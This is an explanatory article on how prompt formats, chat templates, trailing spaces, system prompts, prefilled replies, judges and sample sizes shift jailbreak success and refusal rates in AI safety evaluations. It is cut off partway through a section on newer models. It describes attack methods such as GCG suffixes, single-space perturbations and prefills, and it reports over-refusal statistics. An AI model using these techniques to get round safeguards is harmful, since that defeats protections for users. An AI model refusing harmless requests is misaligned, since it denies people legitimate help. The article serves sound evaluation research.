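# How prompt formats, chat templates, generation settings and automated judges change AI safety evaluation scores

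## How a refusal rate or jailbreak success rate is produced

Developers train large language models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud, weapons or harassment, but the training does not always work. People have found many ways to get a model to help by rewording a request or changing the text around it. Researchers call these techniques jailbreaks or attacks. To measure how reliably a model refuses, researchers send it a list of harmful requests, with or without an attack, and count how often it refuses or helps.

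The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines to answer. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a judge classifies the model's reply as complying, under a stated attack and stated settings. The judge is usually software that reads the replies. Both rates depend on the whole test procedure, much of which is separate from the model, but papers and leaderboards print them next to a model's name, which makes them look like facts about the model alone.

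### From one request to a percentage

A benchmark is a fixed, published list of test items. One item might be a request for a plan to run a fake charity.

If the evaluation includes an attack, the attack comes first. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack as a transformation: a function that takes the original request and returns a different prompt. With no attack, the function returns the request unchanged. (Some attacks leave the wording alone and change the model's settings instead.)

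The prompt then goes to the harness, the software that formats prompts, runs the model, calls the judge and computes the score. The harness puts the prompt into a list of chat messages, often after a system prompt, which is an instruction that a product's developer or operator writes and that the user normally never sees. The target model, whose safety the researchers want to measure, takes one long string of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, so the harness uses a chat template to turn the list into that string. The template adds special tokens, which are reserved for marking structure, such as the start of a user turn or the end of a reply. Some evaluations also add a prefill, a few words at the start of the model's reply that the model then continues.

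The model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a decoding rule picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can draw a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. The reply ends when the model produces a special end-of-reply token or reaches a length limit that the researchers set.

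Finally, a judge assesses the reply alongside the original request, not the attacked version, because the original states what the attacker wanted. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. It returns 1 if the reply counts as a success for the attack and 0 if not. Some judges instead return a score between 0 and 1, so evaluators have to choose a cut-off. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) used 0.5 for one such judge in *Position*, a paper on the unreliability of safety evaluations.

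The harness does this for every request and takes the average. Write Pᵢ for the i-th request, Rᵢ for the reply to it, J for the judge and n for the number of requests:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ)

If the judge returns 1 for 31 requests out of 100, the ASR is 31%. The arithmetic is trivial, and nearly everything that can go wrong is hidden inside Rᵢ. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, slightly simplified, the reply is

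Rᵢ = L(τ(Pᵢ); φ)

where L is the target model, τ is the attack and φ is the configuration: system prompt, temperature, length limit and whatever other settings govern the model's output, the chat template among them. One more ingredient does not show up in either line. A study can send each request once, or send it many times and count a success if any reply is harmful. Written out in full, then:

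ASR = F(dataset, attack, target model, configuration, judge, rule for counting attempts)

Only one of the six is the model, but changing any of them can change the percentage. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) includes reply length in its definition of ASR. It writes the target model as f with a subscript T, where T is the number of tokens the model generates, and assumes greedy decoding. Under that definition, an ASR reported without the reply length is incomplete.

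Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is also slightly inaccurate. The usual unit is the attacker's goal, meaning the original request. Fifty rewordings of the fake-charity request are fifty attacks, but they normally count as one entry in the average.

### The requests

Five public benchmarks supply the requests in much of this literature.

- AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which describes 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions; later papers count 520 in the dataset.
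- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text only and 110 that pair text with an image.
- JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, has 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless ones on matching topics.
- StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, chosen so that a good answer would be specific and easy to check.
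- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

These lists overlap. Chao and colleagues took 18% of their harmful behaviours from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. The lists are also less varied than their sizes suggest. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts are requests for bomb-making instructions.

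Papers that use the same benchmark may also test different requests from it. HarmBench contains 100 behaviours about reproducing copyrighted text, which need a separate judge, and many researchers leave them out. Beyer and colleagues used the first 100 HarmBench prompts for one experiment and the 300 non-copyright prompts for another, and stated both choices. In other work, they found evaluations on 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, in many cases with little or no record of how the researchers chose them.

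The choice of requests also determines what the percentage measures. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports results on conversations it chose because its existing models were handling them badly. Choosing hard cases is sensible because an easy test stops separating good models from better ones. But OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so a 10% failure rate on such a set does not mean that one in ten harmful requests gets through in daily use.

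### Why the refusal rate is not one minus the ASR

Some replies neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply, so the refusal rate and the jailbreak success rate need not add up to 100%.

Some replies refuse and then help anyway. Röttger and colleagues classified every reply by hand, with a separate category, partial refusal, for these cases. On their 200 unsafe prompts, the 2023 model Mistral-7B-Instruct without a system prompt fully refused 23.5%, partially refused 12.5% and complied with 64%. Its refusal rate is therefore 23.5%, or 36% if partial refusals count as refusals. Newer models still produce mixed replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes replies that decline the explicit request and then give practical detail close to it. In one, the model would not name a dose for an injection but described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic graded strictly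 on purpose and flagged many such replies even when they discouraged drug use. A more lenient judge could reasonably have passed some of them.

Other replies don't refuse but are still useless to the attacker. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a translation attack with a published attack success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The model answered, but its full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. A judge that only checks for refusals would count all of these replies as successes.

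Suppose that, of 100 replies to harmful requests, 55 are clean refusals, 5 refuse first and then supply the harmful content, 15 are useless rambling and 25 comply. The refusal rate is 60%, and the ASR is 30% if the judge looks for harmful content. Both figures are correct, but subtracting the ASR from 100% gives 70% rather than the refusal rate, because the 5 mixed replies count toward both rates and the 15 rambling replies count toward neither.

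The large developers have moved towards counting harm instead of refusals. OpenAI's main metric for disallowed content, "not_unsafe", checks that the reply contains nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate", the share of replies that did not facilitate the harm. This differs from a refusal rate because a reply that steers the user somewhere safe also counts as a good result. When there is no attack and each request gets one reply, the harmless response rate is one minus the ASR.

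### Why over-refusal belongs next to it

An attack success rate (ASR) does not measure over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful. A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" has an ASR of zero, but it is useless. Measuring over-refusal takes a second set of requests that look harmful but are not.

XSTest measures whether models refuse safe prompts that use the same words as dangerous ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. Röttger and colleagues ran three well-known 2023 models on its safe and unsafe prompts, all at temperature 0. The table shows the percentage of responses that were full or partial refusals.

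| Model | 250 safe prompts | 200 unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38 + 21.6 | 99.5 + 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8 + 0.8 | 23.5 + 12.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 + 2 | 97.5 + 2 |

Llama 2 and GPT-4 score nearly the same on the unsafe prompts but differ widely on the safe ones. Mistral does very well on the safe prompts and poorly on the unsafe ones.

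JailbreakBench includes the same check by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. The harmless partner of the fake-charity request asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations for personal gain. A model that understands the requests refuses only the harmful one, while a model that reacts to the topic refuses both. Chao and colleagues concede that some of the harmless items are borderline and that developers might disagree about them, so a few "over-refusals" on this benchmark may reflect a developer's policy.

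Current models refuse far fewer benign requests than earlier ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1, without a system prompt, gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused 0% of benign ones. On the claude.ai website, with a near-final version of the product's system prompt, the harmless rate rose to 99.53% and over-refusal rose to 0.34%. The rise in over-refusal was small for the gain in harmless responses, but the harmless rate alone would have hidden it. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra likewise discusses both safe handling of unsafe requests and unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. By contrast, Beyer and colleagues found that many academic papers on defences check whether a defence damages the model's general abilities but never test for over-refusal.

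### How much of a score is chance

Even with every setting fixed and documented, a different set of 150 requests of the same kind would give a somewhat different percentage, because the benchmark is a small sample of the harmful requests somebody could make.

Beyer and colleagues calculate the sampling error for a run with 75 successes in 150 requests. They treat each request as a coin toss with an unknown probability p of success. The standard deviation of the observed share is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 0.5 and n = 150 is 0.0408, or about four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.417 to 0.583. So even if no setting changes, a reported ASR of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to 58%.

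The interval shrinks only with the square root of n. Around an ASR of 50%, the same calculation gives a margin of roughly ±14 points for 50 requests, ±10 for JailbreakBench's 100, ±5.5 for StrongREJECT's 313 and ±4.3 for AdvBench's 520. AdvBench's true margin is somewhat wider, because the calculation treats requests as independent, but its two dozen prompts on one subject will tend to succeed or fail together.

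Comparisons between models are less certain than single scores because both scores vary by chance. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published claim that OpenAI's o1 beat other leading models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on both safety and over-refusal. Reading the counts off a chart, they estimated that o1 handled 274 of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts correctly and Sonnet handled 247. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 0.4% of the time. On XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the counts were 232 and 222, a gap that chance would produce about 12% of the time, so the public data could not support the over-refusal claim. The original paper also had larger internal datasets, and Beyer and colleagues accept its overall finding. The same four-percentage-point gap would have needed about 400 safe prompts to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. Their test treats the two models'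 results as independent samples, although both models answered the same prompts. A test that used only the prompts where the models' results differed might have been more sensitive.

Beyer and colleagues grant that a few dozen requests are enough to show a large effect, and that strong attacks can require hundreds of thousands of model computations per request. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests tested, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 93%. But a hundred requests are too few to reliably detect a difference of five or ten points.

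### What the interval leaves out

The binomial interval estimates only how much the score might change with other requests of the same kind if everything else stayed the same. It doesn't account for other changes to the test. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (±0.73 points) without a system prompt and 99.53% (±0.08 points) on claude.ai. The difference of almost five points is much larger than either margin.

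Random noise raises a score on one sample and lowers it on the next, so it averages out as the sample grows. Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction every time. If a judge consistently mistakes a certain harmless reply for a harmful one, a larger benchmark will give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss random noise and systematic error using the social science terms reliability and validity, and argue that validity is the more serious concern when people compare attack success rates.

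Their clearest example of a systematic error in the dataset comes from a large jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, which reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's usage policy. Complying with one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on such a list mostly reflects answers the model was allowed to give, and adding a thousand similar requests would not correct the error.

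Whether a systematic error matters depends on the claim. If it raises every model's ASR by ten points, the scores are wrong but the ranking and the gaps between models stay the same. An error that raises only one model's ASR can make equally safe models appear different, and confidence intervals will not reveal the problem. Evaluation settings can cause either kind of error, so a comparison needs evidence of how each setting affects the models being compared.

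## Chat templates, special tokens and whitespace

A chat template has to match the conversation format used in the model's training. Developers train a base model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on conversations in a particular format, which varies by developer. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running open models, gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which share a base model. Mistral's format puts markers around each user message, while Zephyr's puts a speaker label before every message. The guide warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers, but it gives no figures and refers to general performance rather than refusals.

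### One harmless message

Meta illustrates the format for its Llama 3.1 models with the question "What is the capital of France?" The harness starts with two messages, a system message and the user's question. The template flattens them into a single string with these parts, in order:

1. a marker for the beginning of the text;
2. a header naming the role "system" (an opening marker, the word itself and a closing marker), then a blank line;
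3. a line with the model's knowledge cut-off, a line with today's date, a blank line, the words "You are a helpful assistant" and an end-of-turn marker;
4. a header naming the role "user", then a blank line;
5. the question, then another end-of-turn marker;
6. a header naming the role "assistant".

The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, with a single token for each marker. The model's reply starts after the last header. Hugging Face warns that without that header, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

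Whitespace is also part of the format. According to Meta's *Llama Models* page, the specified newlines must still be there when the prompt reaches the tokenizer. The date line means that the same evaluation can send a slightly different prompt on a different day. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a software toolbox for jailbreak research, warns that dates inserted this way cause small inconsistencies that are hard to detect, and recommends storing every token sent to the model.

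### Three ways to get it wrong

The most basic mistake is to send the question without a chat template. The model then gets only the text of the question, with nothing to mark it as a user's message or to show that an assistant's reply comes next. It may still answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing a quiz. This mistake is easy to make in lm-evaluation-harness, a program for running benchmarks, because it leaves out the template unless the user sets a command-line flag. The Transformers library used to supply a default template for models that came without one, but the default could be wrong for the model. The library stopped doing this because it "led to various issues", according to a reply in the forum thread *Chat_template is not set & throwing error*.

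A subtler fault is a wrong end-of-turn token. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists two ending markers for Llama 3, one for the end of a message and one for the end of the whole text. If the harness puts the end-of-text marker after the question about France, the prompt becomes a finished document followed by an assistant header. A harness that stops only at the end-of-text marker can also let the model keep generating after its reply ends, and the judge then has to grade the extra text.

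The third fault is a single space after the assistant header. The prompt looks correct on a screen, but the tokenizer adds a token for the space, so the model receives a different sequence and has to start its reply after a lone space.

Some tokenizers add a beginning-of-text marker automatically, so a researcher who applies the chat template and then tokenizes the result can end up with two. Hugging Face's guide says that these duplicates hurt performance and explains how to prevent them.

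### What a damaged template does to the score

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) examines the parts of templates separately. The study is mainly about training, but it includes tests on three small, unmodified chat models, using 1,600 prompts (five for each of 320 HarmBench behaviours) and HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. The "plain layout" in the table below labels the instruction and the response in ordinary words, without special tokens. The figures are ASR in per cent.

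| Input format | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct chat template | 12.2 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| Without start and end markers | 16.4 | 15.7 | 32.4 |
| Without role labels | 22.3 | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| Plain layout | 35.4 | 17.8 | 33.9 |
| Request alone | 35.7 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

Every damaged format gave a higher ASR than the correct one, but some of the differences could be due to chance. The five prompts for one behaviour will tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, which is the cautious assumption, a difference must be about five to seven points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Most of Gemma's changes are around that size or smaller, while the larger changes for Llama and Qwen are well above it.

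More damage to the template does not always mean a higher ASR, either. Qwen complied most often when its prompt kept part of the template but lost the role labels, even more often than when it had no template at all.

The most important finding for comparing models is that omitting the chat template changed the three models' scores by very different amounts. With the correct template, Llama and Gemma have nearly the same attack success rate (ASR), but when both receive the bare request, Llama's ASR is 21 points higher than Gemma's. A harness that omitted the template for every model would therefore report a safety gap that users of the chat interface would not encounter.

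### Why refusals weaken outside the format

This is partly because developers teach refusal during fine-tuning, using examples in the chat format. A bare request looks more like the web pages and books from earlier training, which the model learned to continue. Much of the fine-tuning evidently carries over to such requests, since even the worst cell in the table above is below 50%, but this isn't guaranteed.

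Another, more specific explanation concerns the part of the template between the request and the reply. In a language model of this kind, the computation at each token can draw only on what came before, so the markers after the request are the last positions at which the model can process the complete request before it produces the first word. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed that models' safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered in this region, a pattern they called "template-anchored safety alignment". They found it in a range of aligned models, and also found that detaching the safety mechanism from the region looked promising as a defence against jailbreaks.

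If refusal depends on those tokens, removing or altering them should weaken it. The Llama and Qwen results fit this prediction, though Gemma's fit it less well. How much a model depends on its template seems to vary by model, and an evaluator cannot assume it in advance.

### The trailing space

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) accidentally added a space to the end of the template for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, during another experiment, and the model began answering harmful requests. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* reports their follow-up test of the same change on eleven open models, using 100 requests from AdvBench.

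| Model | ASR, normal template (%) | ASR, one space added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 100 |
| Guanaco-7B | 36 | 100 |
| Falcon-7B | 73 | 84 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 58 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8 | 62 |
| MPT-7B | 15 | 21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1 | 72 |
| Guanaco-13B | 12 | 93 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0 | 0 |

The researchers classified replies by searching for refusal phrases, and counted any reply without one as harmful, even gibberish. When they read 80 replies themselves, they found that this method had labeled 74 correctly. That error rate cannot explain a jump from 3% to 100%, but either it or chance could explain MPT's six-point change.

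Lin and colleagues traced the effect to tokenization. Tokenizers merge common combinations of characters, and in English a space nearly always comes before a word, so the space usually becomes part of the word's token and rarely gets its own. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of web text through the models' tokenizers and found that the token after a lone space was most often a number. None of the models began a reply with a number under the normal template, but many did when the space was added. A reply that starts with "1." is likely to become a list of steps, and refusals seldom start that way.

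Both generations of Llama resisted the trailing space. Llama 2 seems to have done so because it already starts every reply with a lone space token, so an extra space in the prompt is nothing unusual. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 instructions, but put a space in front of the replies for only one of them. In a repeat of the trailing-space test, the copy trained with the space had an ASR of 23%, compared with 99% for the other.

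These models are old, so the result may not apply to current ones. Two findings remain more relevant. The first is that an ordinary capability benchmark may not reveal a template error. When Lin and colleagues gave Mistral-7B school mathematics problems, the extra space lowered its score only slightly, so a researcher who checked a harness this way could see a plausible number and conclude that the template was fine.

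Developers also documented their templates poorly. Of the eight model families, only four had a paper that described the template used in fine-tuning, and only five had a template configuration in their Hugging Face upload. Llama 3 and ChatGLM had both. MPT had neither, so anyone evaluating it had to work out the format some other way.

### One attack, six set-ups

Models now usually come with a chat template, but it can still be unclear which version is correct. When Llama 3.1 was new, the Hugging Face user ricklamers reported in *Update for correct tool use system prompt* that the system prompt implied by the site's template might be wrong. The template's author replied that a decision was on the way. In *Update tokenizer_config.json*, SebastianBodza (2024) asked the maintainers of a compressed copy of the model to adopt the revised official template. They did, but said they still had to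 update their other copies. Two researchers who used "the default template" in August 2024 may therefore have sent the model different text.

Beyer and colleagues measured how such choices can affect an attack's score, using one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and one attack, GCG, which comes from the same 2023 paper as AdvBench. GCG is an automated search that uses the model's weights to find a string of tokens to append to a request. They ran it for 250 steps on each of the first 100 HarmBench prompts. They report a cumulative ASR, which counts a request as a success if the attack worked at any step, so these figures are higher than a single attempt would give.

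| Chat template | Token filter | Number format of weights | ASR | Difference from first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Strict | BF16 | 0.77 | – |
| Hugging Face default | Strict | BF16 | 0.85 | +8 points |
| Meta | nanoGCG | BF16 | 0.78 | +1 point |
| Meta | Non-ASCII characters allowed | BF16 | 0.73 | −4 points |
| Meta | Strict | Int8 | 0.71 | −6 points |
| No system message | Strict | BF16 | 0.47 | −30 points |

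The token filter discards candidate strings that no user could send. NanoGCG, the official code for the attack, has its own filter. BF16 stores each of the model's weights in 16 bits and int8 in 8 bits, so int8 uses less memory but loses some precision. Beyer and colleagues describe all six set-ups as honest attempts that a researcher might make.

The paper reports that Meta's template with the strict filter lowers ASR by "8%" compared with the Hugging Face template, and that the int8 model has "14%" lower ASR, but both figures are percentage points. The 14-point difference reflects both the template and the quantization, since it compares the int8 model under Meta's template with the BF16 model under Hugging Face's. Compared with the matching BF16 row, int8 lowered ASR by 6 points. The text pairs the 0.85 result with the official GCG filter, but the table pairs it with the strict one. This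 discrepancy hardly matters, since switching the filter changed the score by only one point elsewhere.

Chance could explain some of the remaining differences. If the rows are treated as independent samples of 100 requests each, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 8 points between the templates about 15% of the time, and one as large as the 6 points between number formats about a third of the time. GCG also picks its candidates partly at random, so repeating the same row would not give exactly the same score. The table therefore doesn't prove that Hugging Face's template makes this model easier to attack, but scores ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable set-ups with a system message, and many papers have reported improvements smaller than that 14-point range.

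The attack worked much less often without a system message, and the drop to 47% is too large for chance to explain. This may surprise anyone who thinks of system messages as a safeguard. Beyer and colleagues use this result to argue that evaluators should include a system message where the developer's instructions call for one.

### A space that disappears from the text

Llama 2 starts every reply with a lone space token, which protected it in the trailing-space test but complicates measuring attacks on it. GCG scores its candidates by how probable they make a fixed opening for the reply. If the harness omits the initial space token from that opening, the search optimizes for a sequence that the model almost never produces, and it has to lower the probability of the space before it can make progress on anything else.

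Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-2-7B with and without the space token, on the first 100 HarmBench prompts. They used Meta's template and no system prompt, as Meta recommends for this model. After 250 steps, the cumulative ASR was 91% with the token and 63% without it. The 28% reduction reported in the paper is in percentage points; in relative terms, omitting the token removed nearly a third of the successes. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

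Reading the replies would not have revealed the problem, because software strips out many whitespace characters when it converts tokens back into text. A reply that begins with a space token can therefore look identical on screen to one that doesn't. The tokenizer doesn't add the missing token, even when the template is otherwise correct. The only reliable check is to compare the token IDs of the intended opening with those the model generates, and Beyer and colleagues urge developers to do this by hand.

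*AdversariaLLM* also reports gains of up to 28% from correcting tokenization, for the same attack and model on HarmBench's non-copyright requests. Tim Beyer is the corresponding author of both papers, so this is not independent confirmation.

This error makes the model look safer than it is, while the trailing space makes a model look more dangerous than it would be behind a correctly built chat interface. A reader who learns only that a paper "had a whitespace bug" therefore can't tell which way to correct the score.

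### Attacks that nobody could type

Some tokenization faults affect whether a measured attack is possible. A search such as GCG works directly on tokens, but a user of a hosted model sends text, and the provider's software applies the template and the tokenizer. This process can't produce every sequence of tokens, so the search may find an attack that no user could send.

Suppose a request ends in "sun" and the search finds a successful attack by appending a token for "flower". The search tested two tokens, a sequence that no text can produce if the tokenizer has a single token for "sunflower". When the attack is written out as text, the model will receive that single token instead.

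Existing tools try to catch such cases by turning the appended string into text, tokenizing it again and checking that the same tokens come back. But they check the string on its own, so they can miss merges with the request before it, as in the example, or with the template after it. *AdversariaLLM* avoids the problem by tokenizing the whole conversation at once.

The paper compared the two filters on 3,000 GCG runs, which produced 750,000 candidate prompts. The older filter rejected 54.7% of them and the new one 56.4%, a difference of roughly 13,000 candidates that the older filter had let through. 94% of the runs had at least some of these candidates, and in the worst cases up to 15% of the prompts that had passed the older filter were impossible to send.

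This may not matter much for the headline ASR, which was 0.78 with the official filter and 0.77 with the strict one in the experiment on Llama 3.1. It matters more to someone who tries to reproduce a single successful string from a paper through a chat service, where the string may not work.

Researchers broadly agree that an attack should not be able to insert special tokens, because chat services don't let users do so. Beyer and colleagues found that both nanoGCG and HarmBench's version of GCG often fail to filter these tokens out. One reason is that developers sometimes add control tokens to a tokenizer after building it, and the official filter misses them.

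### Templates in training

A template can also change the model before any evaluation starts. Fine-tuning a safe chat model on harmless data can erode its refusals, and Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that the templates used in training and deployment strongly affect how much. They recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment, which greatly reduced unsafe behaviour on three fine-tuning datasets.

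Budathoki and colleagues asked the same question in September 2026 about distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". They used three pairs: Llama 3.1 8B teaching Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B teaching Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen 2.5 7B teaching Qwen 2.5 3B. All the students had been through safety training already. The training data were about 11,400 harmless instructions with reference answers, and the quantity to minimize was

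L = (1 − α) × L_CE + α × L_KD, with α = 0.5

where L_CE measures how poorly the student predicts the reference answers and L_KD how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. One version of each student saw the data in its chat template and the other saw them in the plain layout. The main evaluation used the chat template for everyone. A further test used the plain layout, and putting the two side by side changes the picture. The figures are again ASR in per cent; SORRY-Bench is a refusal benchmark that covers 44 categories of unsafe request.

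| Student | SORRY-Bench, chat | SORRY-Bench, plain | HarmBench, chat | HarmBench, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before distillation | 26.7 | 35.2 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| Llama, trained in plain layout | 27.4 | 50.6 | 29.8 | 33.3 |
| Llama, trained in chat template | 30.9 | 54.4 | 39.8 | 42.6 |
| Gemma, before distillation | 16.0 | 19.9 | 11.6 | 17.8 |
| Gemma, trained in plain layout | 19.2 | 41.0 | 14.3 | 34.8 |
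| Gemma, trained in chat template | 51.4 | 71.5 | 19.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen, before distillation | 36.3 | 44.9 | 17.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen, trained in plain layout | 34.9 | 57.7 | 17.8 | 38.4 |
| Qwen, trained in chat template | 41.0 | 54.1 | 30.8 | 38.6 |

In the two chat columns, training in the chat template was worse for safety every time than training in the plain layout. Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench more than tripled after training in the chat template, but rose by about three points after training in the plain layout. The study therefore suggests distilling in a plain layout and then deploying with the chat template.

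One objection is that the chat-trained students may simply have learned more. They improved more on ordinary instructions (Llama's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 19.8 to 29.0, against 24.8 for the plain layout), and a model that has become better at following instructions may also follow harmful ones. The paper's counterexample is Llama on HarmBench, where the student distilled in the plain layout had a higher ASR than one given ordinary fine-tuning in the chat template, although it was less capable. But the plain-layout figure of 29.8% is doubtful because it falls to about 12.5% under each of two other versions of the distillation objective, and with those values the argument no longer works.

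Evidence from inside the models is more persuasive. For each layer, the researchers took the average internal activation on harmful prompts, subtracted the average on harmless ones and scaled the result to length 1. The model separates the two kinds of request along this "refusal direction". They then compared each student's direction with the original model's by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical. Students trained in the plain layout scored 0.97 to 0.99, while those trained in the chat template scored 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama, so training in the chat template had changed this direction more. In a small test on 40 prompts, adding the original direction back to the plain-layout students lowered ASR in all three families.

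The paper is less convincing when it names the student's chat template as the main cause of the harm. Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench rose by 2.3 points when only the student used the template, 0.9 when only the teacher did, and 35 when both did. Llama's ASR on HarmBench changed by about one point in either mismatched case and by 28 when both used the template. The harm seems to require the template on both sides, as the researchers also say, and the difference between the two mismatched cases is too small to be strong evidence that the student's matters more. The experiments are also limited to small students, one harmless dataset and a form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

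The plain-layout columns complicate the study's advice. On SORRY-Bench, the students that looked almost unharmed in the chat test were 13 to 21 points worse than the originals when the researchers tested them in the plain layout they had trained in. The main evaluation missed much of the damage because it never used that layout. The chat figures are still the relevant ones for a model that people can reach only through a chat interface, but people who download open weights can use any format they like. In two of the six comparisons, Gemma on HarmBench and Qwen on SORRY-Bench, the plain-trained student scores as safer than the other student in the chat test but less safe in the plain test.

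## System prompts and pre-filled replies

Most chat templates have a slot for a system prompt before the user's first message. Changing the system prompt can make a model more or less likely to refuse the same request. A prefill goes after the request, at the end of the string.

### How a system prompt goes missing or appears

A benchmark is usually a list of requests, and a harness that sends only those requests sends no system prompt. The model may still receive one, because some templates insert default text when the harness supplies none. Deployed products also add their own system prompts. For example, an evaluation of Claude Fable 5.1 without the claude.ai prompt would have understated how safely the model behaved on the website.

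A single leaderboard can mix models tested with and without a system prompt. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared 56 models on 440 unsafe requests. Most models got no system prompt, but the researchers followed the conventions of existing open-source software for some. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Qwen models the line "You are a helpful assistant", and gave Vicuna and Dolphin models prompts of their own.

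System prompts can change how models rank on safety. GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, with its one-line system prompt, complied with 16% of the requests, and Llama-3-8b-instruct, with no system prompt, complied with 22%. In a separate test with a system prompt about being helpful, Llama-3-8b-instruct complied with 11%. Llama therefore looks less safe than GPT-3.5 by six points without a system prompt and safer by five points with one. The two models' prompts may have been worded differently, but a ranking that reverses like this is unreliable.

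### The SORRY-Bench ablation

That separate test was an ablation, which changes one part of a set-up at a time. Xie and colleagues ran five models under five conditions. The "safety" prompt stressed both safety and helpfulness, while the "helpfulness" prompt stressed only helpfulness. For the wrong template, they removed the formatting tokens. For the prefill, they started each reply with a few words of agreement. The figures are the percentage of the 440 requests that the model complied with.

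| Model | No system prompt | Safety prompt | Helpfulness prompt | Wrong template | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 14 | 2 | 10 | 44 | 62 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 12 | 4 | 7 | 28 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | 22 | 9 | 11 | 22 | 76 |
| Llama-3-70b-instruct | 35 | 19 | 34 | 33 | 84 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 18 | 11 | 15 | 26 | 37 |

A paper could therefore report that Llama-2-7b-chat complies with either 2% or 62% of unsafe requests, with no change to the model's weights.

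The safety prompt lowered compliance in all five models, by more than chance would explain. The helpfulness prompt also lowered compliance in all five, which is odd because it doesn't mention safety. In three of them the drop was four points or less and could be noise, and only Llama-3-8b-instruct showed a large drop.

The two Llama generations differ most in the wrong-template column. Without the formatting tokens, compliance tripled for the smaller Llama 2 model and more than doubled for the larger one, while it changed by no more than two points for both Llama 3 models. However, the later Llama-3.2-3B complied about three times as often without its template in tests by Budathoki and colleagues, so the result for these two models shouldn't be generalized to all Llama 3 models. The prefill raised compliance by about 50 points in both generations.

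Gemma's safety ranking among the five models depends on the test condition. It ranks in the middle without a system prompt, and it complies more often than Llama-3-8b-instruct under the wrong template. With a prefill, it is the safest by 25 points.

All five models date from 2023 or 2024. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on human labels to act as the judge. Its agreement with people was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good enough for measuring differences of this size. The absolute levels need more careful interpretation, because some of the 44 categories, such as legal advice, cover requests that many developers want their models to answer.

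### Tests on newer models

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five newer models. Their benchmark consists of protein-design tasks in three tiers: harmless human proteins, proteins from dangerous pathogens, and a "dual-use" tier that includes toxins. To test system prompts, they used 12 tasks from each tier and collected five replies per task, so each figure below is the refusal rate, in per cent, across 180 replies.

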